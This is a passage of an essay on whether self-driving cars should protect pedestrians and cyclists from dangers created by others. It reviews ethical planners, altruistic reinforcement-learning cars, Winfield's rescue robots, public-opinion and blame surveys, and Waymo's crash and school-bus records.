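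The inequality term can also lead the planner to make somebody worse off without helping anyone. Suppose one path gives the occupant a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 4, while another gives both of them a risk of 4. With equal weights and all other costs the same, the first path scores 5.5 and the second 4, so the planner chooses the second, even though it is worse for the occupant and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down. Designers could prevent it by discarding any path that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody before they add up the costs.

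The deduction for responsibility partly addresses the risk that pedestrians might run in front of a car because they know it will stop. The planner calculates where each road user could legally go. If a cyclist would have to break a traffic rule to be in a collision, the cyclist bears some responsibility for it. Motor vehicles always bear a little because their mass makes them dangerous. The deduction can never reach 100 per cent, so the car gives some weight even to a reckless person's safety. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software may be unable to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

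The researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They tested all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and highways, some recorded in real traffic and some written to be dangerous. Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because collisions hurt them more.

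The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of crashes. They left responsibility out of the test because the other road users did not react to the car, so the results do not show whether the deduction for responsibility would discourage reckless behaviour.

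This planner is fairer than a selfish one to the people the car might hit, but it would still move the car away from Goodall's crosswalk. It calculates collision probabilities only for the car's own planned positions. None of its four terms includes the crash between the distracted driver and the pedestrian, so the next lane looks safe for everyone. To make the car shield the pedestrian, designers would have to add that crash to the pedestrian's risk.

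### Altruistic driving

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained simulated cars to care about how other road users fare, whether or not the cars might hit them. They express the balance as an angle, φ, which they borrow from social psychology:

value of an action = cos φ × benefit to the car + sin φ × benefit to others

When the angle φ is 0 degrees, the car counts only its own benefit. At 45 degrees it weighs its own benefit and others' equally, and at 90 degrees it counts only others'. Suppose yielding delays the car by 2 seconds and saves another car 5 seconds. The value of yielding is then −2 cos φ + 5 sin φ, which is above zero when tan φ is greater than 2 ÷ 5, so the car yields if φ exceeds about 22 degrees.

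In this formula, tan φ has the same effect as k, the weight on other people's collisions in the simplified crosswalk score. The crosswalk threshold of k = 0.005 corresponds to an angle of about 0.3 degrees. A car's angle could therefore be too small for it to let anyone merge but large enough for it to shield a pedestrian, as long as its measure of benefit included injuries to third parties. Like k, the angle does not depend on who causes a collision.

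In the simulation, benefit had more to do with making progress on the road. A vehicle on a slip road had to merge onto a highway that carried both self-driving and human-driven cars. The self-driving cars learned through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. At each step they could speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or do nothing. They shared sensor data but not their planned actions. Each was rewarded for its own progress and smoothness and for the progress of nearby vehicles, with a much larger reward when the merge succeeded. The simulated human drivers used standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes, with varying levels of politeness drawn from data on real people.

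Toghi and colleagues tested the trained cars in 2,000 new episodes. When all the self-driving cars were altruistic, 12.2 per cent of merges failed, 12.8 per cent of episodes included a crash, and the average distance travelled was 334 metres. When only one was altruistic, 74.4 per cent of merges failed, 74.5 per cent of episodes included a crash, and the average distance was 269 metres.

These differences are large partly because of how the researchers built the test. They chose starting positions in which the merge needed every self-driving car to cooperate, so a single altruistic car had little chance of making it possible. Vehicles could not stop on the highway or the slip road, so any vehicle that failed to merge hit a barrier. This is why the crash figures are so close to those for failed merges. On a real slip road, the driver can often slow down and wait, and one car can sometimes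 open a gap on its own. The large reward for a successful merge also dominated the training. The results therefore show that the cars learned to cooperate in the manoeuvre the researchers rewarded, but are little evidence of how they would behave in rarer or more dangerous situations.

Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many levels of altruism, and the level with the fewest crashes and failed merges lay between complete selfishness and complete selflessness. In a separate comparison, failed merges fell from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent when the researchers made sure that each car's data included the merging vehicle.

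In one episode a self-driving car slowed down, changed lanes to make room for the merging vehicle, and then changed lanes again to pass a slower driver. Its braking delayed the people behind it. Toghi and colleagues assessed fairness by measuring average distances, and found that both human-driven and self-driving cars travelled further than when the self-driving cars were selfish. But an average can rise even when the drivers directly behind are worse off. In another of their examples, two self-driving cars deliberately slow one human driver so that another can reach an exit. The delay is probably too small to count as harm, though the driver might reasonably question whether the cars had the right to impose it.

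Designers could combine this kind of altruism with RSS by applying φ only to manoeuvres that the distance rules permit. For example, a car could slow down to open a gap, but not brake harder than the driver behind was entitled to expect.

### Winfield's rescue robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues built robots that would not only give way but also leave their route to keep another robot out of danger. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a simulator of itself and its surroundings, called a consequence engine. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, looking 10 seconds ahead, and estimated how dangerous each would be for the robot and for anyone nearby.

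In one thought experiment about how a robot chooses its actions, the robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot scores the outcome of each action for itself and for the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If it stands still or turns left, it is safe but the person falls in, which scores 10 for the person. If it goes straight on, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them but prevents the fall. When every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot does whatever is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it turns right.

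A strict no-harm rule would forbid this, because the robot itself would hit the person. The robot's own rule also sets no limit on what it may sacrifice. That would be acceptable for an empty delivery vehicle, but a car that followed the rule could put its occupant through any crash that made a pedestrian slightly safer. Even a tiny difference in the person's predicted safety takes priority over everything else. A car in traffic would detect such differences almost constantly, so it would need a threshold like the intervention inequality to complete a trip.

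In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person and drove towards a virtual hole it could not detect. When only this robot was in danger, the rescuer headed it off in every run and then continued to its own destination. The robots came close enough to trigger the second robot's ordinary collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. The report of this trial does not give the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

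Winfield and colleagues then put two robots in danger at about the same time and ran the experiment 33 times:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The rescuer saved at least one robot in 19 runs, or about 58 per cent, and saved 22 of the 66 robots. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explains that the rescuer had time to save one robot even in the runs where it saved neither. It started towards one, detected that the other was in danger, changed direction and reached neither in time. The researchers had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should decide it.

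The failure probably stems more from planning than from ethics. The robot chose again every half second, with no penalty for switching. Designers could add a small penalty for abandoning a rescue, so that the robot switched only if the second danger became clearly worse. A car that plans a new path at every time step, as Geisslinger and colleagues' does, could waver in the same way between two manoeuvres that would each have worked.

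*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* describes later tests with humanoid robots in which the rescuer could first call out "danger!". If the other robot replied that it had understood, the rescuer stopped treating it as irresponsible and did not intervene, even though the other robot was still heading for the danger. This respects the other party's choice and would avoid some false alarms. A car could sound its horn before doing anything riskier, although a pedestrian looking at a phone may not respond in time, and the car might not recognise a response.

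Critics say that machines like these only have a wider range of safe behaviour and should not count as ethical. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, reply with the example of a child about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Someone who stops her keeps her safe, but also does something morally good because of the intention behind it. They grant that a robot has no intentions, but say that its designers' good intentions make its behaviour ethical as well as safe. Designers don't need to settle this question, since a car that stops a child from being run over is worth having whether people call it ethical or just very safe.

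### Turning a helper into a threat

Vanderelst and Winfield later warned that a robot built to help people can be changed into one that harms them. The most cautious response would be not to build such robots. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and his co-authors want all intelligent machines that could cause harm to be designed to avoid unethical outcomes, but they think it far from clear that anyone should build machines that reason about ethics. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* also recommends that every robot at least avoid unethical outcomes. It describes software that evaluates the consequences of a robot's actions as a logical next step, though a technically very hard one.

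Winfield and his co-authors propose several safeguards for anyone who does build machines that reason about ethics. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of the public would examine the machine's rules before it was used. The machine would record every ethical decision, and reviewers would check them all during a probationary period. After that, investigators would examine only accidents and near misses. These measures should catch bad rules and unexpected behaviour, but records mostly help after the event, and a review before release cannot catch later changes.

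Restricting cars to the no-harm principle would not remove the risk from intruders either, because any self-driving car is a heavy machine under software control that has to predict where people will be in order to avoid them. Benevolence adds the authority to take unusual action near other people, which is a good reason to keep a separate no-harm check that the benevolent software cannot change. An intruder would then have to defeat both the software and the check, though somebody with enough access might still manage it.

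### From the laboratory to the road

A car with a perfect record in a simulator may still be unsafe in traffic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash rate of one driving program almost exactly. Engineers then install a new program that very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model this confusion, because the old program never caused it, so its accuracy for the old program doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate for the new one.

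This is a particular problem for benevolence because few drivers have seen a car hold its place in front of an approaching vehicle or slow down on a highway to protect a stranger. Some might swerve or brake in surprise, and others might learn to take advantage of the car's behavior. Geisslinger and colleagues' simulated road users did not react to the car, so they could do neither. Those in Toghi and colleagues' simulations reacted according to formulas, and the researchers call their model of human drivers conservative and limited.

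None of these tests measured how often a car would raise a false alarm in real traffic either. The researchers told Winfield's robot where the hole was. Cameras around the arena tracked every robot, and a nearby laptop ran the simulations. Geisslinger and colleagues modelled uncertainty about where people would go, but not the chance that the car had misidentified them. The mathematical proof of RSS concerns the car's decisions and assumes that the car's hardware and software work correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors separately.

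Cars also move much faster than Winfield's robot. In the 10 seconds that the robot looked ahead, it could travel at most a metre, while a car at 30 mph covers about 134 metres. The robot could turn towards a danger, turn back and try again, and still sometimes save both of the others. A car that started a protective manoeuvre and then changed course might end up across two lanes with traffic approaching.

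Road testing would answer some of these questions, but serious crashes are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or roughly 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. They prove that a car whose true rate is one crash in a given number of hours still has at least a 13 per cent chance of driving that long without one. To show that a car was a thousand times safer than people, a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and the researchers think it would have to start again after any change to the planning software. None of the four designs includes an estimate of how often a car would meet a different kind of danger, one it did not create but could prevent. A safety case for protective interventions would need that estimate and evidence of how real drivers and pedestrians respond to them.

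## What people want from self-driving cars, and whom they blame

Nobody can observe how the public reacts to protective cars until companies build them, but researchers can ask people what they want a self-driving car to do and whom they would blame if it failed. Most researchers have asked about emergencies in which the car itself is about to kill somebody, so the answers are better evidence about harm minimisation than about benevolence.

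### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran the six surveys in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, paid them 25 cents each, and excluded the roughly 10 per cent who failed an attention check. In the typical scenario, a car is about to run over several pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its passenger.

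In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. For a single pedestrian, 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger, and approval rose with the number saved.

People were much less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with somebody else, such as a family member. Their median likelihood of buying a car that always protected its passengers was 50 out of 100. For a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, it was 19, although on average they still rated the sacrifice as moral.

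In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program to buy for themselves. A program that killed a pedestrian to save ten others did well on all three measures. Respondents seem to have objected more to being sacrificed themselves than to sacrificing one person to save ten.

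Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call this a social dilemma. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller wanted the state to solve by making harm minimisation compulsory. But the last two surveys suggest the public would resist this. Among 376 people, average support for legally enforcing such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario, even when the car would save ten lives. Among another 393, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

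The researchers warn that a law requiring sacrifice could put people off a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevented. In an invented example, self-driving cars would save 1,000 lives a year and the law would save five more each year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take 200 years to make up the loss.

That warning depends on how well people's stated intentions predict what they buy. The respondents were not a representative sample, and few of them are likely to have ridden in a driverless car. The researchers thought that opinion might shift, because the surveys were done "at the very beginning of a new public issue". People who hail a driverless taxi don't have to buy the car, so the purchase question may matter less to them. Asking regular passengers the same questions would show whether experience changes the answers.

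The surveys also describe a car that will kill pedestrians unless it does something certain to kill its own passenger. This puts the car in the position of Foot's tram driver. Someone who refuses to buy a car that would kill him might still accept one that risks giving him a sore neck to protect a pedestrian from another driver.

### Staying on course

The Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016, put similar dilemmas to far more people. In each of 13 scenarios per session, visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill. In one example, the brakes fail, and the car can either hit three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

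The Moral Machine, an online game, measured nine preferences, including one for staying on course instead of swerving. People in North America and many European countries favoured inaction more than people elsewhere. But visitors around the world generally preferred to spare the larger group, and to spare people over pets, so favouring inaction did not mean they opposed all swerving. The visitors were volunteers, and they knew exactly who would die in each scenario.

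A car that stays on course and hits somebody still causes harm, so the Moral Machine cannot show whether people think a car may do nothing while two other road users collide.

People answering a questionnaire have time to think about what sounds right, but the virtual-reality study in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* gave participants four seconds to decide. Researchers in Osnabrück, Germany, tested 216 people and analysed the choices of 189. Participants wore a headset and drove through fog at a constant 36 km/h. When human figures appeared ahead, they could change lanes with the arrow keys but could not brake.

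Nearly everyone spared the larger group. Only seven of the 189 participants hit the larger group when the choice was between one adult and two, or one and six, and 12 did when it was between one and four. The researchers then put one adult on the pavement and between two and seven on the road. Participants always started on the road, so they had to steer onto the pavement to save the larger group. Most did, although the best-fitting statistical model placed the switch to the pavement between two and three people on the road. This goes against both a preference for inaction and Hübner and White's special protection for uninvolved people.

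In another set of trials, the driver could avoid a group only by going over a cliff. In the best model, participants switched to self-sacrifice when the group reached between four and five people, though about half were willing to sacrifice themselves for even the smallest group. This is more generous than the American purchase figures would suggest, but the cliff was virtual and participants were in no real danger. They were also drivers choosing for themselves, whereas a company would be choosing for a passenger who may not have consented.

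The study has other limits. The average participant was 24, and about two-thirds were men. Some said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anybody, and one drove into the group instead of over the cliff for that reason. Fifteen people dropped out because they felt nauseous or disagreed with the set-up. If those who disagreed were the most reluctant to hit anyone, the remaining participants would seem more willing to sacrifice some people to save others than the public is.

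### Blame for swerving and for failing to swerve

People might dislike a car's decision without holding anyone responsible for it, so researchers have also studied blame directly. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) uses short stories about a car in the right-hand lane of a mountain road. In the "missed intervention", a man is walking ahead in that lane and the brakes fail. The left lane is empty, but the car stays in its lane and kills him. In the "bad intervention", the man is in the left lane and the right lane is clear, but the car swerves into him.

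The researchers varied who was in control. Some cars had only a human driver or only a machine. In others, one drove while the other monitored and could override it. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how blameworthy it was and how far it had caused the death. The table gives the combined averages from the second study, of 779 US residents. The machine's score averages the ratings of the car and the company that made it.

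| Who was in control | Blame after a bad swerve: human | Blame after a bad swerve: machine | Blame after a failure to swerve: human | Blame after a failure to swerve: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 85 | 18 | 76 | 36 |
| Human driving, machine monitoring | 24 | 78 | 73 | 49 |
| Machine driving, human monitoring | 83 | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Machine alone | 30 | 81 | 33 | 76 |

In the bottom row, the machine gets only slightly less blame for failing to swerve than for swerving into the man. A company could not escape blame by making its cars passive, at least when its own car hits somebody. This fits the no-harm principle. The empty lane also meant that the car could have saved the man without harming anyone else.

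When a human and a machine shared control and both failed to act, the human took more of the blame. In a later version of the research, Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) put the difference at about 17 points in each of the first two studies. The difference was under 4 points in the third study, where the driver had to hit either one pedestrian or five, 11 points in the fourth, and under 3 in the fifth, which was the largest, with 2,000 participants. The researchers worry that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly and suggest that federal rules may be necessary.

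A fully driverless car does not shield its maker from blame in this way. In the table, the blame people give the machine for failing to swerve rises from 49 or 60 with a human in the loop to 76 without one. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* found a similar pattern among 396 people who read about crashes with pedestrians. They gave the user of a fully autonomous vehicle little blame, but gave the manufacturer and the government a lot. A regulator who approves a protective manoeuvre can therefore expect some of the criticism if it goes wrong.

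Other studies disagree about whether people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023), people blamed an autonomous vehicle more than a conventional one, and trusted it less, in five of six simulated accidents. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances. This result matters more than one from another online sample would, because judges decide real cases and ought to be better at ignoring who was driving.

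The evidence on partly automated cars is also mixed. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis) describes research in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. But *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) reports a study in which drivers got most of the blame for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Some of this conflict may come from differences in the crash stories, since blame depends on whether one party or both made a mistake. That doesn't explain everything, because Awad and colleagues found almost equal blame for humans and machines when only one of them had erred.

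People also assign some blame to occupants. In the table, the passenger of a fully automated car gets about 30 points of blame despite having no control over it. Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that participants in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars and robotaxis more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants expected people who chose a driverless car to foresee what might happen, though they did not think these occupants had more control. A passenger could fairly find this harsh if the company never told him how the car would behave in an emergency.

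### When another driver causes the crash

The finding most relevant to the crosswalk case is that people can hold a self-driving car's company liable even for a crash that was not the car's fault. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023), people noticed that the car's occupant was not in control and imagined that a human driver would have avoided the crash. They concluded that the technology had stopped the occupant from protecting himself, and judged the company more liable than either the driver or the manufacturer of an ordinary car. People who distrusted self-driving cars were more likely to respond this way.

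A car that stays put to shield a pedestrian invites this complaint. The distracted driver would be at fault, but the injured occupant could correctly point out that the next lane was free and that he would have moved into it. In many crashes, we can only guess whether a better driver would have avoided the injury, but here the car's records would show that it could have moved and chose to stay. The company would have to explain that it had accepted a minor injury to prevent a probable death. A jury might accept that, particularly if the pedestrian appeared in court, but a cautious manufacturer would see a reason to have the car change lanes.

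People who imagine what a better driver would have done might also blame a car for leaving. If the car pulled away and the pedestrian died, they might well think that a decent human would have stayed, or at least sounded the horn. The participants judged cars that had been hit, not cars that had moved out of the way and exposed somebody else. Until researchers compare the two cases, a company that cites public blame as a reason not to protect strangers has evidence about only one of them.

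### Small sacrifices for strangers

Participants in the surveys and experiments described so far were not asked whether a car should make a small sacrifice to protect someone endangered by another road user. Their approval of killing a passenger to save ten people doesn't answer that question, nor does their refusal to buy a car that would do so, because the sacrifice is far larger and the danger has a different source.

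A British consultation asked about smaller risks. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed people about a self-driving city bus and analysed 1,502 responses. They recruited most of the respondents through Facebook in late 2022 and offered a prize draw, so the sample may not match the British public. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10:

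| Statement about the bus | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| It should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even if passengers risk injury | 6.96 |
| It should put its passengers first if a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable | 5.23 |
| It should break a traffic rule to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| It should not break a traffic rule to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
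| It may take more risks to make up lost time | 3.39 |

The first statement is more realistic than the American dilemmas because it mentions a risk of injury instead of certain death. Respondents leaned towards protecting the pedestrian, though they were far from unanimous. They also weren't choosing a car to buy, and might feel differently about one carrying their own children. Because the bus itself would hit the pedestrian, even this statement concerns the no-harm principle.

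The consultation question closest to benevolence was about emergency vehicles. Participants thought that a self-driving vehicle should obey the traffic rules by default, even if breaking one would help an emergency vehicle get through. Making way for an ambulance is a small favour to a stranger, because the self-driving vehicle did not create the patient's danger. The participants' answer does not show that they oppose helping, since they might have welcomed a lawful way to do it, such as pulling into a gap.

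Reed and colleagues also held two three-hour workshops with 15 people in total. These participants insisted that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules of the road, whereas the survey respondents wanted the bus to break a rule to avoid a collision. The researchers suggest that people may have understood the scenarios differently. They propose showing people simulated vehicles in controlled situations and asking whether the vehicles' behaviour is acceptable.

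That method would suit Goodall's crosswalk case. Participants could watch the car stay or leave, with the occupant's likely injury ranging from none to severe and the pedestrian's chance of death from 1 to 50 per cent. Half could take the occupant's position and half the pedestrian's. The researchers could also include false alarms, since people who approve of one successful rescue may lose patience with a car that keeps stopping for no reason.

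### Whether public opinion should decide

Even with better surveys, people would still disagree about what designers should do with the results. Reed and colleagues want cars to follow an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of the values that society expects a car to respect. They argue that a car cannot work out those values from driving examples, so people have to supply them. They want the communities that live with the cars to contribute, and a government agency to oversee the process so that unhappy residents can express their views when they vote. The function could vary by place and change as expectations change.

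This is appealing because pedestrians face risks from self-driving cars whether or not they choose to ride in one. But what people prefer may not be what a car ought to do. The virtual-reality researchers acknowledge that copying human behaviour may commit the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of treating how things are as proof of how they should be. Their participants tended to spare the young at the expense of the old, which German rules forbid a car to do. In the Moral Machine, people in more unequal countries had a stronger preference for saving those of high social status, which hardly anyone would want engineers to build into a car, even if many people voted for it.

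Designers who want to follow people's preferences must also decide which ones to follow. The American respondents approved of self-sacrificing cars but were reluctant to buy them, so a car based on their moral ratings would be the opposite of one based on their buying plans. When asked whether the British bus should put its passengers first, a quarter of respondents chose the exact midpoint and the rest were spread out on both sides, so the average of 5.23 gives designers little guidance.

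Critics of the Moral Machine add that it narrowed the debate to extremely unlikely dilemmas, neglecting wider ethical concerns. The consultation partly avoided this problem by asking about everyday matters, and it found broad support for several "ethical red lines": self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, should not take risks to save time or money, and should protect all road users equally.

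Public opinion seems a better guide to what passengers will tolerate than to equal protection. Passengers are the best judges of how much delay or hard braking they will accept for a stranger's sake, and a company that ignores them may lose their business. But the people who need equal protection may be outnumbered. If drivers outnumber cyclists in a city, most voters there could support a program that unfairly moved risk from cars to bicycles.

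## What vehicles on public roads have shown

Voters can judge self-driving cars by their record in ordinary traffic as well as by imagined emergencies, because driverless taxis have been on public roads for years. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. US regulators require companies to report their crashes, so outsiders can check how well the cars meet the no-harm principle, but it is much harder to find out whether the cars protect anyone else.

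### Crash rates

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The human figures come from police records, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. It used the same method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

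In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the federal crash reports up to the end of 2024 and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The paper is a preprint and may still change after review.

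The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
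| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Any nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance. In the IIHS analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 60 to 75 per cent for the 68 per cent reduction, and 68 to 89 per cent for the 81 per cent reduction. Waymo's figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even allowing for luck in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent.

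The two analyses find similar reductions in injury crashes, although they start from very different human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. The rough size of the reduction is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage.

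Both comparisons use the average human driver, which is a lower bar than the careful and competent driver in Britain's draft principles.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, since nobody inside can get hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants. Across all the companies that report driverless crashes, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28 per cent of the more serious ones injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of that gap. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag rate was lower by the same proportion as its injury rate.

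One group of road users could fare worse even if the average is good. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above the human one. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 62 per cent below the human rate to more than three times higher. Waymo's later figures are more reassuring, with nine crashes that injured cyclists where the human rate would predict 65. If that result holds, the cars meet the European experts' condition, at least for cyclists, that no group should face greater risk than before.

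### Who caused the crashes

Waymo's totals include every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault, but the no-harm principle mainly concerns crashes the cars cause. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times.

Jang found the same pattern across the industry. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For driverless cars in the more serious crashes, the ratio was 0.121 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). They hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind.

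Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles rear-end Waymos 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-end cars driven by humans. The interval runs from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often, so the reduction is uncertain, but there is no sign of an increase. An increase might have meant that Waymos brake too suddenly and so share responsibility for these crashes.

Another problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions, then compared the results with a separate record of where the vehicles made contact. The contact record showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the companies' descriptions. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the IIHS researchers used the same descriptions to judge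 who contributed to each crash. Jang's ratio of 0.121 is better evidence because it comes from the contact record.

Insurance claims are another check, because liability insurers pay for damage their customers are responsible for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers generally, and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent against drivers of newer cars with modern safety features.

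Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviews 45 crashes from six months of 2025 and attributes most of them to human error. Waymo was most clearly at fault in a crash in Austin, where a front wheel came off its car. Fault is harder to assign in some other crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The SUV's driver evidently made a mistake. But if the Waymo had prompted the maneuver, for example by stopping needlessly, it would have contributed to the danger without hitting anyone.

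### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

A car can also impose an unreasonable risk without crashing. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. During the 2025–26 school year, cameras on buses in Austin repeatedly recorded Waymos driving past. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that one car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that none of the incidents involved a collision. Crash statistics therefore do not include them.

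Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 23 by late January. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. Pausing service at those times would have been an easy precaution while engineers fixed the fault.

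One of the later incidents was partly a human mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board. A Waymo stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Six vehicles in all passed that bus. This gives some support to Waymo's claim that people do no better, but other drivers' violations do not make the car's behaviour reasonable.

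In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating its cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations may mean the fault is gone, but a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

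A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The NTSB found she had got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. She had minor injuries.

This is good evidence of fast braking, but Waymo's comparison takes the starting speed of 17 mph as given. A braking car loses more speed per foot towards the end of a stop, so a small difference in starting speed can greatly change the speed at impact. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that began at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her. NHTSA is investigating how the cars should behave near schools at busy times, including how fast they should drive, and the same question arises under the no-harm principle.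 The car responded well once the child appeared, but it may have been going too fast for a street where that was likely to happen.

### Protecting people from other drivers

Driverless cars respond to dangers that other people create, at least when the danger is to the car itself. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's error. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports that in every simulated event, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury more than a model of an unimpaired human who was watching the danger.

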